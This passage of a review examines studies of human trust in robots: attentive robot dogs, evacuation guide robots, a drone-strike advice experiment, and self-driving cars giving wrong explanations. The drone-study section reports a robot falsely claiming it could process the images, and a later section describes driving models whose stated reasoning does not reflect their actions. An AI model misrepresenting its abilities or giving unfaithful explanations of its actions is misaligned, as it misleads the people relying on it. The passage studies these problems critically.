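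The researchers varied the dog's competence and its attentiveness, which gave four groups. A competent dog found useful cubes and spun on the spot beside them. An incompetent dog found only one useful cube in the whole search, and otherwise found nothing or led the student to useless cubes. An attentive dog followed the student closely during the student's turns. It did a "happy dance", running and hopping on the spot, if the student found a useful cube, and shook its head and then lowered it if the cube was useless. An inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react. Every student heard beforehand that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

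### Wrong answers to unrelated puzzles

The student and the dog then moved on to nine puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing and four options for filling the gap. The dog looked over the board and stood next to the answer it recommended before the student chose. It was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, but wrong on five of the other six, and the student did not learn which answers were correct.

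Manor and colleagues counted how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog. The effect of the dog's attentiveness on this count depended on how well the dog had searched (F(1,76) = 4.61, p = 0.035). When the dog had searched poorly, students followed more of its wrong recommendations if it had been attentive, about as many as they followed from dogs that had searched well. Students' questionnaire ratings of cognitive trust showed the same pattern more strongly (F(1,76) = 12.96, p < 0.001).

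In interviews afterwards, students in the four groups expressed high trust or a strong sense of collaboration in these proportions:

| The dog | High cognitive trust | High affective trust | Strong sense of collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good searcher, attentive | 72% | 81% | 90% |
| Good searcher, inattentive | 68% | 18% | 50% |
| Poor searcher, attentive | 68% | 79% | 75% |
| Poor searcher, inattentive | 30% | 19% | 15% |

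If the groups were equal in size, the published test statistics imply that attention raised cognitive trust ratings by about 2.1 standard deviations for dogs that searched badly and about 0.5 for dogs that searched well. They also imply that searching well raised the ratings of inattentive dogs by about 1.4 standard deviations but made almost no difference to those of attentive dogs. In Lee and See's terms, trust in the attentive dog had very poor resolution, because a large change in how well it searched barely affected the ratings.

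The evidence from the puzzles is weaker. The follow-up comparison between attentive and inattentive poor searchers only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and each student's score was based on five puzzles. Groups of about 20 are too small to show that students followed the attentive poor searcher and the good searchers equally often. No group solved the puzzles without the dog, so it is unclear how many of the errors that matched the dog's would have happened anyway. A student who picked at random among the three wrong answers would have matched the dog a third of the time.

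Students' trust in the good searchers is a poor standard for how much to trust the dog on the puzzles. All the dogs gave the same recommendations, and more than half were wrong, so the good searchers deserved no more trust here than the poor ones. Students seem to have carried their trust over from the search, although finding a cube behind a bush is weak evidence of skill at abstract reasoning. Of those who had worked with a competent dog, one said "it was always right" and another "it was never wrong", though they may have been thinking only of the search.

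Students whose dog was inattentive and searched poorly followed its bad advice least often, but they were not necessarily better at judging the dog, because they may have ignored its good advice as well. Manor and colleagues analysed only the wrong recommendations, and most of the right ones were for puzzles so easy that students hardly needed help.

### Why attention might look like ability

Manor and colleagues draw two explanations from the interviews. Students did not expect a machine to be attentive, so they took the attention as a sign of advanced technology. One said the dog had sensed her, which "shows how sophisticated it is". Others identified with the dog and forgave its mistakes because they had missed cubes themselves.

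A less emotional explanation is that the students may have trusted the dog partly because its reactions suggested that it understood the task. To dance at useful cubes and shake its head at useless ones, a dog would have to recognise the symbols and know which ones the message needed. The hidden researcher supplied that knowledge, but the students could reasonably have credited the dog with it. Students with a poor searcher also had to find most of the useful cubes themselves, so they would have seen more of these correct reactions. Testing a dog that followed people closely but reacted the same way to every cube would help separate the effect of attention from that of apparent understanding.

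Attention can raise cognitive trust even when people know nothing about a robot's performance. *Attentiveness* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2024) studied a simple robot resembling a desk lamp that looked and leaned towards people as they described their plans for the future. People trusted its abilities more when it did so. Performance seems to have less influence on affective trust. In *Trust Interplay*, by Manor, Parush and Erel, a robot's performance affected cognitive trust but not affective trust. The robot dog produced the same result. Affective trust averaged 3.5 out of 7 for attentive dogs and 2.4 for inattentive ones, whatever their competence. Even the attentive dogs scored below the middle of the scale, although most of the students who had worked with one spoke of it warmly.

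When a robot's competence stayed the same, its warmth had a smaller effect on cognitive trust than on affective trust. Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *What's on your mind?*, asked 40 people to discuss personal concerns with a robot called Navel, using cards from a divination deck. One version had a lively face, spoke warmly and remembered people's names and earlier topics. The other was neutral and distant. Warmth clearly raised affective trust (5.07 against 4.36, p = 0.009), but the rise in cognitive trust was only marginally significant (4.63 against 4.30, p = 0.087). The difference in cognitive trust is about half a standard deviation, similar to the implied effect of attention on trust in the good searchers. Some of the extra cognitive trust may have been deserved, since remembering what someone said earlier is a useful ability.

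Manor and colleagues suggest that a robotic arm in a warehouse could lean towards a worker, look at them and make cheerful gestures to keep their trust despite occasional errors. This might help a worker who would otherwise give up on a good arm after one bad day. But if the results with the dog carry over, it would also make a bad arm harder to tell from a good one. Manor and colleagues acknowledge that neither task had meaningful consequences for the students, and a worker with more at stake might be less forgiving.

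### Effort and the sense of commitment

A robot can also seem to put effort into shared work, which may make people more willing to do their own part. Researchers call that willingness a sense of commitment. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) defines it for situations where one partner wants to reach a goal and the other's contribution is crucial to reaching it. The second partner feels committed to the extent that she is motivated by her belief that the first expects her contribution.

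In their example, two factory workers, Polly and Pam, smoke together on a balcony every afternoon, though they have never agreed to. If Polly does not turn up one day, she may feel that she owes Pam an explanation, and more so if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there.

Commitment concerns what a person will do herself, not what she trusts her partner to do. A firefighter might wait for a search robot that is struggling over rubble because it seems to be trying, but still doubt its report. Another might trust the report completely but leave before receiving it because of a more urgent call. Michael and Salice see a connection between trust and commitment, since a person who senses that a robot is committed to her may be more willing to rely on it. However, the experiments on effort mainly tested the person's commitment to the robot.

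Székely, Powell and colleagues, in *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, analysed how long 26 people kept playing a dull video game. Each participant steered a snake left and right to collect apples, while a partner steered it up and down. New apples appeared more and more slowly, the apples earned no reward, and participants could end a round whenever they liked. An algorithm made the partner's moves, but participants believed their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa that they had seen practising in two videos.

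Before each round, an animation showed the partner solving a captcha, a puzzle made of distorted characters, to unlock the game. A hard captcha had 12 characters and took 16 to 20 seconds, while an easy one had three and took 4 to 8 seconds. Participants played for 83.5 seconds on average after a hard captcha and 74.0 seconds after an easy one.

Hard captchas also kept participants waiting longer, which might have made them want a longer game in return. An earlier experiment makes this less likely, because when participants knew their partner was an algorithm, its apparent effort had no significant effect on how long they played. But Székely and colleagues did not test whether the effect was larger with the supposed robot than with the algorithm, so the comparison is only suggestive.

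The extra ten seconds probably achieved very little. Once a round had lasted a minute, the game was programmed to wait more than a minute before showing the next apple, so most people would have been steering around an empty screen. Persistence is useful when a slow robot will eventually succeed, but it could also keep someone waiting for a robot that won't.

### Does a robot's patience make people more patient?

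In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment*, Vignolo, Powell and colleagues used a physically present iCub to test whether people repay a robot's effort. The robot taught 35 people sequences of five movements and demonstrated a sequence again if someone failed to copy it. In one block of trials it repeated the sequence patiently, taking 39% longer, and in the other it did so hastily, taking 25% less time. Between these lessons, participants taught the robot five-letter words by drawing them in the air, and the robot usually asked them to repeat the word.

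The researchers measured how much people slowed down and lengthened their pauses on the second attempt, as a careful teacher might. They expected more of both when the robot was patient. These are the average increases in pause time:

| Order of the two blocks | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty robot, then patient robot | 0.35 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Patient robot, then hasty robot | 0.35 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

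In the first block, people made the same extra effort for both robots. They kept doing so if the robot became more patient, but stopped if it became hasty. Drawing speed followed a similar pattern. The interaction between the robot's behaviour and the order of the blocks was significant for both speed (p = 0.007) and pauses (p = 0.012). Vignolo and colleagues had not predicted this interaction, and they call for a replication.

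The result looks more like people reducing their effort when a patient robot turned hasty than like the boost to commitment the researchers describe. People who had seen only one of the two worked no harder for the patient robot than for the hasty one. Ratings of the robot's intelligence did not differ significantly between the conditions, so there is no sign that people who worked harder for it also thought it more capable.

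The robot's patience did not come from understanding the person. The researchers had programmed its movements in advance, and a hidden experimenter decided whether each person had copied a sequence correctly. The robot could not read the words people drew, and its requests to repeat them came at the same points for everyone, regardless of how clearly they had written.

### A responsive robot with no hidden operator

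A robot that manages its own conversations can misunderstand people in ways that a hidden operator would prevent. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* reports a pilot study in which Misty II, a small social robot, used speech recognition and a language model to talk with 29 people. Each person worked with Misty to investigate another robot's disappearance. They first had five minutes to pick a culprit from 24 suspects by asking yes-or-no questions that only Misty could answer. They then had ten minutes to find the missing robot using technical logs, and Misty could give only general advice about these.

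In the neutral condition, Misty gave basic guidance and otherwise helped only when asked. In the responsive condition, it also estimated people's emotions from their words, encouraged them and offered help when they seemed stuck. For example, it might say it could see they were frustrated and suggest reasoning through the problem together.

In five sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of the exchanges, and the researchers left these out of their main analysis. The averages for the other 24 people were:

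| Measure | Neutral robot | Responsive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on the questionnaire that included feelings (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust, judged by how often the robot performed well (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Overall accuracy in the tasks | 60% | 66% |
| People who identified the culprit | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |
| Exchanges with helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Exchanges with misleading or unhelpful remarks | 8% | 2% |
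| Exchanges in which the robot expressed empathy | 0% | 13% |

Both differences in trust were significant, but neither difference in task success was. The researchers conclude that trust depended more on the quality and tone of the interaction than on success. That is possible, but the responsive robot also gave helpful guidance more often and misled people less, so it deserved more trust as an adviser. Its users were twice as likely to identify the culprit, the one task that required its help. With so few participants, a real benefit of that size could easily fail to reach significance, as this difference did (p = 0.10).

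The robot's expressions of empathy correlated with trust (0.53 and 0.65 on the two questionnaires), but this doesn't isolate the effect of its emotional tone. The neutral robot never expressed empathy, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between the two groups, which also received different amounts of help.

Adding the five failed sessions roughly halved the estimated effect on both questionnaires, to about 7 points out of 100, and the data were then also compatible with no effect. The researchers argue that trust ratings from those sessions reflect the breakdown of the conversation rather than the robot's manner. That is a fair reason to analyse them separately, but people who buy such a robot will also experience its failures to understand them. The researchers acknowledge that the robot's manner may also have influenced which conversations broke down, in which case excluding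 them could exaggerate its benefit.

Even in the better sessions, speech recognition failed in almost a quarter of exchanges. Misty also misunderstood words that it had heard correctly. It sometimes treated "orange hair" as different from the "red hair" in its records, so a person could ask a sensible question and then eliminate the right suspect. Encouragement would not reveal that mistake, but if Misty had replied that the suspect's hair was red, not orange, the person might have noticed that they and Misty were using different words for the same colour.

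### Attention with and without understanding

The robots in these experiments revealed very different amounts about how they had interpreted the person or the task.

| Behaviour | What a person could learn from it about the robot's interpretation |
|---|---|
| The dog follows a student | It can tell where the student is |
| The dog dances at a useful cube | It can apparently tell which symbols matter |
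| A partner solves a long captcha | Nothing |
| iCub repeats a sequence slowly | It has registered a failed attempt, but perhaps not which movement was wrong |
| Misty offers sympathy | It has guessed the person's mood, rightly or wrongly |

Following someone or working hard on a captcha does not resolve a difference in meaning, so these results cannot show how meaning-alignment behaviour affects trust. They do suggest that when such behaviour seems to increase trust, people may be responding only to the attention and effort it shows. A robot that checks an instruction, for example, also shows that it is listening. Testing this explanation would require a second robot that seems equally attentive but gives no clue to how it interprets the instruction. If trust in both robots rose by the same amount, shared understanding would not have been the cause.

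Chai and colleagues' robot, which described the objects it saw, made an extra effort to show people how it had understood them. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a similar effort with 32 people and Tiago, a mobile robot with an arm. Each person stocked a pretend grocery shelf with the robot's help and prepared a mock injection for a critically ill patient while a timer ran down. Tiago confirmed what it thought half of the participants wanted before it acted, and acted without confirming for the rest.

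The researchers also instructed the software to misinterpret half of the participants in plausible ways, for instance by treating "Can you...?" as a question about the robot's abilities. Communication felt easiest when Tiago understood correctly and acted without asking for confirmation. When it acted on a misunderstanding, people had to notice and correct the error themselves. In the medical task, they valued both partners putting effort into communication more than saving effort.

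Zhang and colleagues measured how well people felt they and the robot understood each other, and how much effort each seemed to put in. They did not measure trust. The confirming robot also described objects precisely, while the other reused people's own words, so the confirmation may not explain every difference. Still, the confirmation gave people a chance to stop a wrong action before it happened. A robot that only looked attentive would not have given them that chance.

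## Wrong advice in an emergency and wrong explanations in a car

Being able to stop a robot's wrong action helps only if people do so. In a staged fire alarm, most people followed a guide robot's directions even though they had watched it lose its way earlier and could have ignored it. In a simulated self-driving car, wrong explanations made people less confident in the car's driving, even though it drove faultlessly. Both results are more complicated than the apparent pattern, in which people forgave errors that mattered more readily than errors that didn't.

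### A guide robot that had already got lost

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, let people see how a robot behaved before giving them a reason to depend on it. Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly students, did not know that the experiment was about emergencies. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, steered by a hidden researcher, led each of them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot guided half of the first 26 volunteers efficiently and took the other half on a roundabout route that included entering the wrong room and circling twice.

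The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through.

All 26 followed the robot, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. The team then tested 16 more people in three new conditions to see what would stop them from following it. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, it directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In an interview with Watry (2016), *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, Robinette says that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot's instructions, two waited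 beside it and three left by the marked exit. So 11 of the 16 in the new conditions followed it.

These groups are small. If only 80% of people would follow a robot that had got lost, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18. The first 26 people also may not have received bad advice. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, so heading for a back exit was sensible, whoever suggested it. Only the six people directed to the blocked room were plainly sent the wrong way.

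### Trust in the robot or in the experimenters

The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure, and Wagner says people seem to believe such robots know more than they really do. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes instead that people in danger shift responsibility onto the robot. That explanation only works if participants felt they were in danger, and Wagner's slides report low scores for realism, although people did become more confused. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that a simulated emergency is hard to make convincing because people know they are in an experiment.

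If the volunteers suspected a drill, they may have trusted the experimenters rather than the robot. The experimenters had asked them to follow it and were unlikely to let it lead them into a fire. Many may not have compared the robot's directions with the exit sign, since Wagner reports that few of them noticed the sign.

Readers commenting on security writer Schneier's post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) objected that a robot labelled as an emergency guide might be bad at finding a meeting room but good at guiding an evacuation, since these are different functions. The objection is fair, but it is weaker here than for the robot dog whose search partners trusted it with unrelated puzzles, because both of the guide's jobs require it to know the building.

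Some evidence counts against the idea that people were only trusting the experimenters. Wagner describes a study by Booth and colleagues in which students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received a security warning. When a robot had an excuse to enter a secure building, 80% opened the door for it. Fifteen students said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. These students complied with a robot without an experimenter's reassurance, but the study does not show that they would trust one as a guide, because opening a door does not require relying on a robot's directions.

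The main finding has held up in a larger sample. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers surprised 112 people with a smoke alarm, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. These people had also come for an experiment, so the result doesn't show whom they trusted.

### Virtual evacuations, where people did mark the robot down

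People were much less forgiving in an online study. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, offered participants a robot guide in each of two virtual mazes. Some robots went straight to the exit, some took a long way round, and some stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Reported trust fell by 53% after poor guidance and was strongly correlated with people's decisions about using the robot (0.745). The guidance in the first maze was direct evidence about the guidance in the second, which answers the objection about different functions.

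People had to notice a failure before they could blame the robot for it. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested whether an explanation could regain people's trust. In a virtual office, a robot led 240 people in a figure of eight around cubicles on the way to a meeting room. When an emergency then began, a crowd of animated figures ran one way while the robot pointed the other.

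| What the robot offered | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| An invitation to follow it | 22% |
| The invitation, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than silence. According to the abstract, even uninformative explanations make people more likely to follow, but according to the conclusion, this effect was not statistically significant. The most persuasive reason was also misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. Believing it did no harm, but it would presumably have worked just as well if the robot's exit had been farther away. In a second experiment, a long explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation.

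The timing of the robot's message also affected trust. Wagner's slides summarise related online experiments in which a robot that had taken a roundabout route tried to repair trust with messages such as apologies and promises. Trust was 23% when the message came straight after the mistake and 70% when it came as people were choosing an exit, although the robot knew the building no better in the second case.

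The virtual and physical experiments differed in the crowd, the presence of an actual robot and what people could see of the alternatives, as well as in danger, so their results do not show that real danger makes people overtrust robots. Wagner, in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), argues that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in real emergencies.

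### A robot that disagreed at random

The people who followed the guide robot had at least seen it work. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use a robot's advice when they never find out whether it is right.

Participants played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously, and the robot warned them that it could be wrong. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.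 The robot disagreed with half of their answers, whether or not they were correct.

| Measure | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Choices about firing that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of second answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

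People rarely changed an answer when the robot agreed with it. The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so it lowered their overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they did take the deaths seriously.

The robot's body made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of the disputed answers when the robot was a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9% when it was a box with cameras that talked in the same way, and 65.1% when the box gave its verdicts as text. The small effect of human likeness seems to have come from conversation rather than from a face.

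Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and participants did trust the robot more than its accuracy warranted. But they had little chance of discovering how accurate it was. When two observers make independent errors and disagree, the best policy is to go with the more accurate one. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, so changing their answers made sense given what they believed.

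The frequent disagreements were only weak evidence that the robot was choosing at random. Someone who is right 72% of the time should disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 32% of trials, and with a random one in 50%. Six disagreements in 12 trials are therefore only about twice as likely with the random robot. Participants erred more by trusting an untested machine too much at the start than by misreading the evidence. The robot had encouraged this trust by falsely saying it was programmed to process such images. The scouting robot's drop in confidence had helped people reject bad advice, but this robot gave no similar signal.

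People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more answers, and Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted its competence and were not merely conforming. But people rated the robot after the task, so they may also have rated it highly because they had gone along with it.

### Faultless driving with the wrong words

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied a machine that always acted correctly but gave wrong explanations. They showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated self-driving car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a flat tyre. The car announced what it was doing and why, aloud and on its dashboard. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with identical driving. The final analysis covered only situations in which the researchers judged the driving faultless.

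| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, as the car brakes for a pedestrian | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" |
| Comfort with relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
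| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

All of these differences were significant. When the car misdescribed its action, people's confidence in its driving was about half a point lower if the action it described would have caused a crash. Comfort also tended to be lower in those cases, but not significantly.

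Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered ratings of the driving. The experiment's design probably enlarged this effect. Participants watched the same drive three times with only the explanations changed, which drew attention to the explanations and may have revealed what the researchers were looking for. Afterwards, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their choices than the car's driving ability, but Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have made accuracy stand out. Nobody was in a moving car, so the reliance figures reflect stated preferences rather than actual reliance. Participants' general trust in self-driving cars did not fall during the experiment, although they felt they understood such cars' decisions less well.

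### Explanations that do not reflect the computation

The researchers wrote the mistakes in the car's explanations themselves, so those mistakes revealed nothing about how the car drove. In a real car, whether a mistaken explanation reveals anything about the driving depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action. A faithful explanation can still be false. For example, if a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist and brakes, its explanation that it braked for a cyclist is faithful but wrong about what was on the road.

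*Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures faithfulness in language models by checking whether the things that most affect an answer are the things the explanation mentions. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, applied a similar idea to four driving models. These take in camera images, write out their reasoning and then plan a path. The researchers kept the images the same but changed the reasoning, for example turning a decision to stop for a pedestrian into a statement that the way was clear. They then measured how much the path moved, using:

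Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

Each d is the distance between the new path and the original one. Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning removes any reaction to wording alone. Changing the meaning moved the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, but a car acting on its stated reasons should change course considerably when "stop" becomes "carry on". In a separate test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the objects that the models had named as their reasons. They conclude from both tests that the models' reasoning is only weakly connected to their driving.

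The earlier study *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reached much the same conclusion by training models with different information. Removing the written reasoning barely affected planning scores, but removing data about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Some systems produce the reasoning and the car's path in parallel from the same visual features, so the path never depends on the reasoning.

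These studies tested models rather than passengers, but a user study of language models suggests how unfaithful explanations could affect people who can't check them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants couldn't verify the answers, and both reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made them accept more answers, right or wrong. Kaufman's participants could see the pedestrian for themselves, and their trust fell when the explanation was wrong. People's trust may therefore depend more on whether they can check an explanation than on whether it is correct.

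*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that language models' explanations of their own answers do, on average, help predict what the models will do in other cases. Some explanations still misled every model used to make the predictions. The average is therefore only limited reassurance to a passenger, since misleading explanations aren't marked as such.

### When a wrong explanation is a warning

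A passenger can usually see whether an explanation fits the road, but not whether it reflects what the car computed.

| | True of the road | False of the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Reflects the computation** | The car says that it is braking for a pedestrian, and it is. | The car has taken the pedestrian for a cyclist, and says so. |
| **Does not reflect it** | The car names the pedestrian but is only copying the car in front. | The car has detected the pedestrian correctly, but separate software writes "cyclist". |

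The mistake in the top right is a good reason to trust the driving less, even if the car brakes in time, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently and confusing them could matter at the next junction. The mistake in the bottom right is a reason to ignore the explanations, but trusting the driving less because of it is a calibration error. The bottom left is the most deceptive case, because the passenger hears a correct reason and has no reason to doubt it until there is a pedestrian and no car in front.

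Suppose one car in ten has poor vision and misnames a road user in 30% of scenes, compared with 2% for the other cars. If the explanation comes from the vision system that guides the car, one wrong name raises the chance that the car has poor vision from 10% to about 63%. The chance stays at 10% if the explanation comes from separate software that makes such mistakes equally often in every car. Good driving is also evidence, so a passenger who has seen the car handle many hazards should need more than one wrong name to decide that its vision is poor.

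Kaufman's participants could not know where the explanations came from, so it was reasonable for them to lose some confidence in the car, although the driving they watched did not justify it. They also had good reason to be less willing to rely on a car that said "merging right" while braking. A passenger who has to decide when to take over needs correct announcements, and could cause an accident by acting on a wrong one even if the car drives perfectly. The car and its explanations together are therefore less trustworthy for that passenger than the driving alone.

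The guide robot's wrong turns were better evidence of its reliability than a wrong explanation would have been, because people had reason to think the turns came from the same ability the robot would need to guide them out of a fire. With driving models like those Manalu and colleagues tested, it is safest to judge the driving itself and to give a fluent, correct explanation no more weight than a clumsy one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest showing passengers separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, but warn that this could mislead people if the two are connected. A manufacturer would have to test whether the systems are connected before telling passengers not to worry about a wrong explanation.

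## Robots that people meet repeatedly or use at work

Someone who works beside a robot for weeks has many more chances to find out how it works than a passenger who hears a car give one wrong explanation. If they learn from those chances, their trust ought to become better calibrated. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed the nursing staff of a care centre for five weeks and found that those who used a robot more felt they understood it better but did no better when tested.

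### A patrol robot in a rehabilitation unit

The robot was a TIAGo LITE, a wheeled machine with a touch screen on its chest. It patrolled the rooms of mostly elderly patients day and night, and entered 7,656 rooms in all. If it detected someone lying on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open, it set off an alert on the staff's phones with a picture of the scene. The staff member who pressed "I handle it" silenced the other phones, dealt with the problem and recorded whether the alert had been true or false. Staff could press "explain me more" for further detail while the alert was active.

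Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part. They answered the same questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, right after it and then weekly, but because of shifts and holidays, only about 15 people completed each round. Six multiple-choice questions tested what they knew about the robot, such as what it does after finding a closed door. They also rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale. The researchers then separated the topics each person had had some chance to learn about (through the tutorial, the explanation button or watching the robot) from the topics they had not.

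In this table, felt understanding runs from 0 to 1. Each question had five options, so guessing would give about 20% correct answers.

| Comparison | Topics | Felt understanding | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | Covered | 0.14 → 0.53 | 13% → 42% |
| Before and after the tutorial | Not covered | 0.16 → 0.41 | 24% → 30% |
| Up to a week of work and at least a month | Could be learned | 0.36 → 0.58 | 30% → 37% |
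| Up to a week of work and at least a month | Could not be learned | 0.27 → 0.45 | 20% → 17% |

The clearest result came from the tutorial, before the robot had done any work. The 19 people who answered both before and after it learned what it covered. They also felt much surer about topics it had never mentioned, though their answers on those topics did not improve significantly.

The evidence from the five weeks themselves is weaker. None of the changes between a week and a month of work was significant, but people who spent more hours logged in to the robot's app felt they understood the robot better. This was true both for topics they could have learned about (a correlation of 0.62) and for topics they could not (0.30). When they were tested, more hours went with lower scores on the topics they could not have learned about (−0.40) and had no significant link with scores on the topics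 they could (0.10).

That last figure may be unreliable. Once work began, only two questions covered topics that nobody could learn by watching, namely how the robot detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door. If someone had read an explanation of one of these, the researchers moved that question to the other category, so the remaining scores came from people who had not asked about it. The correlations were also calculated as if the 67 questionnaires were independent, though at most 31 people filled them in. It is safer to conclude that experience did not improve people's answers than that it made them worse.

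### Why wrong ideas persisted

Gebellí and colleagues think that staff kept inaccurate mental models of how the robot worked because the system gave them little feedback. As staff grew comfortable using the robot, they became more confident about everything to do with it, including things they had only imagined. The reasons people gave for their answers fit this account, since many who were moderately sure of an answer also said they had guessed it.

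Scores barely rose even on topics that staff could have learned about by watching, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that nurses rarely needed the answers. If the robot reports a closed door, a nurse has to go and look, whatever she believes about its sensors. She already understood the robot well enough to do her job, which Clark and Brennan call meeting the grounding criterion. The button also gave its explanations while an alert was active, when she had something more urgent to do than read.

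The same knowledge could help her decide how much to trust an alert. According to one of the explanations, the robot assumes a door is closed when it can find no path into the room. A trolley left in an open doorway might therefore cause a false alert, and someone who knew this could discount alerts from a cluttered corridor but still trust the rest.

The study did not measure trust. Gebellí and colleagues expect trust to track how well people feel they understand the robot, and performance to track how well they understand it when tested. If they are right, trust in a robot could rise for weeks without the robot improving or anyone learning more about it. The scouting robot's confidence statements similarly led the military students to trust it more but know less about its faults. On the ward, the researchers could have measured calibration by asking people how often they expected an alert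 to be true, then comparing the answers with the staff's records of true and false alerts.

Gebellí and colleagues warn against letting the gap grow, because people who suddenly discover how little they understand may become frustrated and abandon the robot. Their later paper, *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), proposes a robot that records what each user knows and adjusts the detail of its explanations accordingly. The record would have to draw on which questions users can answer, because they may hear an explanation without understanding it.

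### A guide robot that says why it has stopped

More feedback during use might prevent the problem. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) had six blind people walk through a museum once a week for three weeks with a suitcase-shaped guide robot that gave plenty of feedback. When the robot stopped, a language model used its camera image to announce the reason, such as suitcases ahead. The person could ask for a description of the surroundings, speak to bystanders themselves or press a button to have the robot ask people to move or help.

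On average, the six participants let the robot do the talking in 48% of cases in the first week and 77% in the second and third weeks. Three of them did so more than 80% of the time from the start, so the rise came from the other three. One went from 20% to 100%, another from 0% to 55%, and the last from 0% to 57%, then down to 13%.

Hata and colleagues describe this as growing trust, and one man said he trusted the robot more. But the most common reason people gave was that the robot's voice carried better than theirs in a noisy crowd. One woman's reason was that she was shy about calling out to strangers. Ratings of the robot's competence, which included its reliability, showed no consistent trend over the three weeks.

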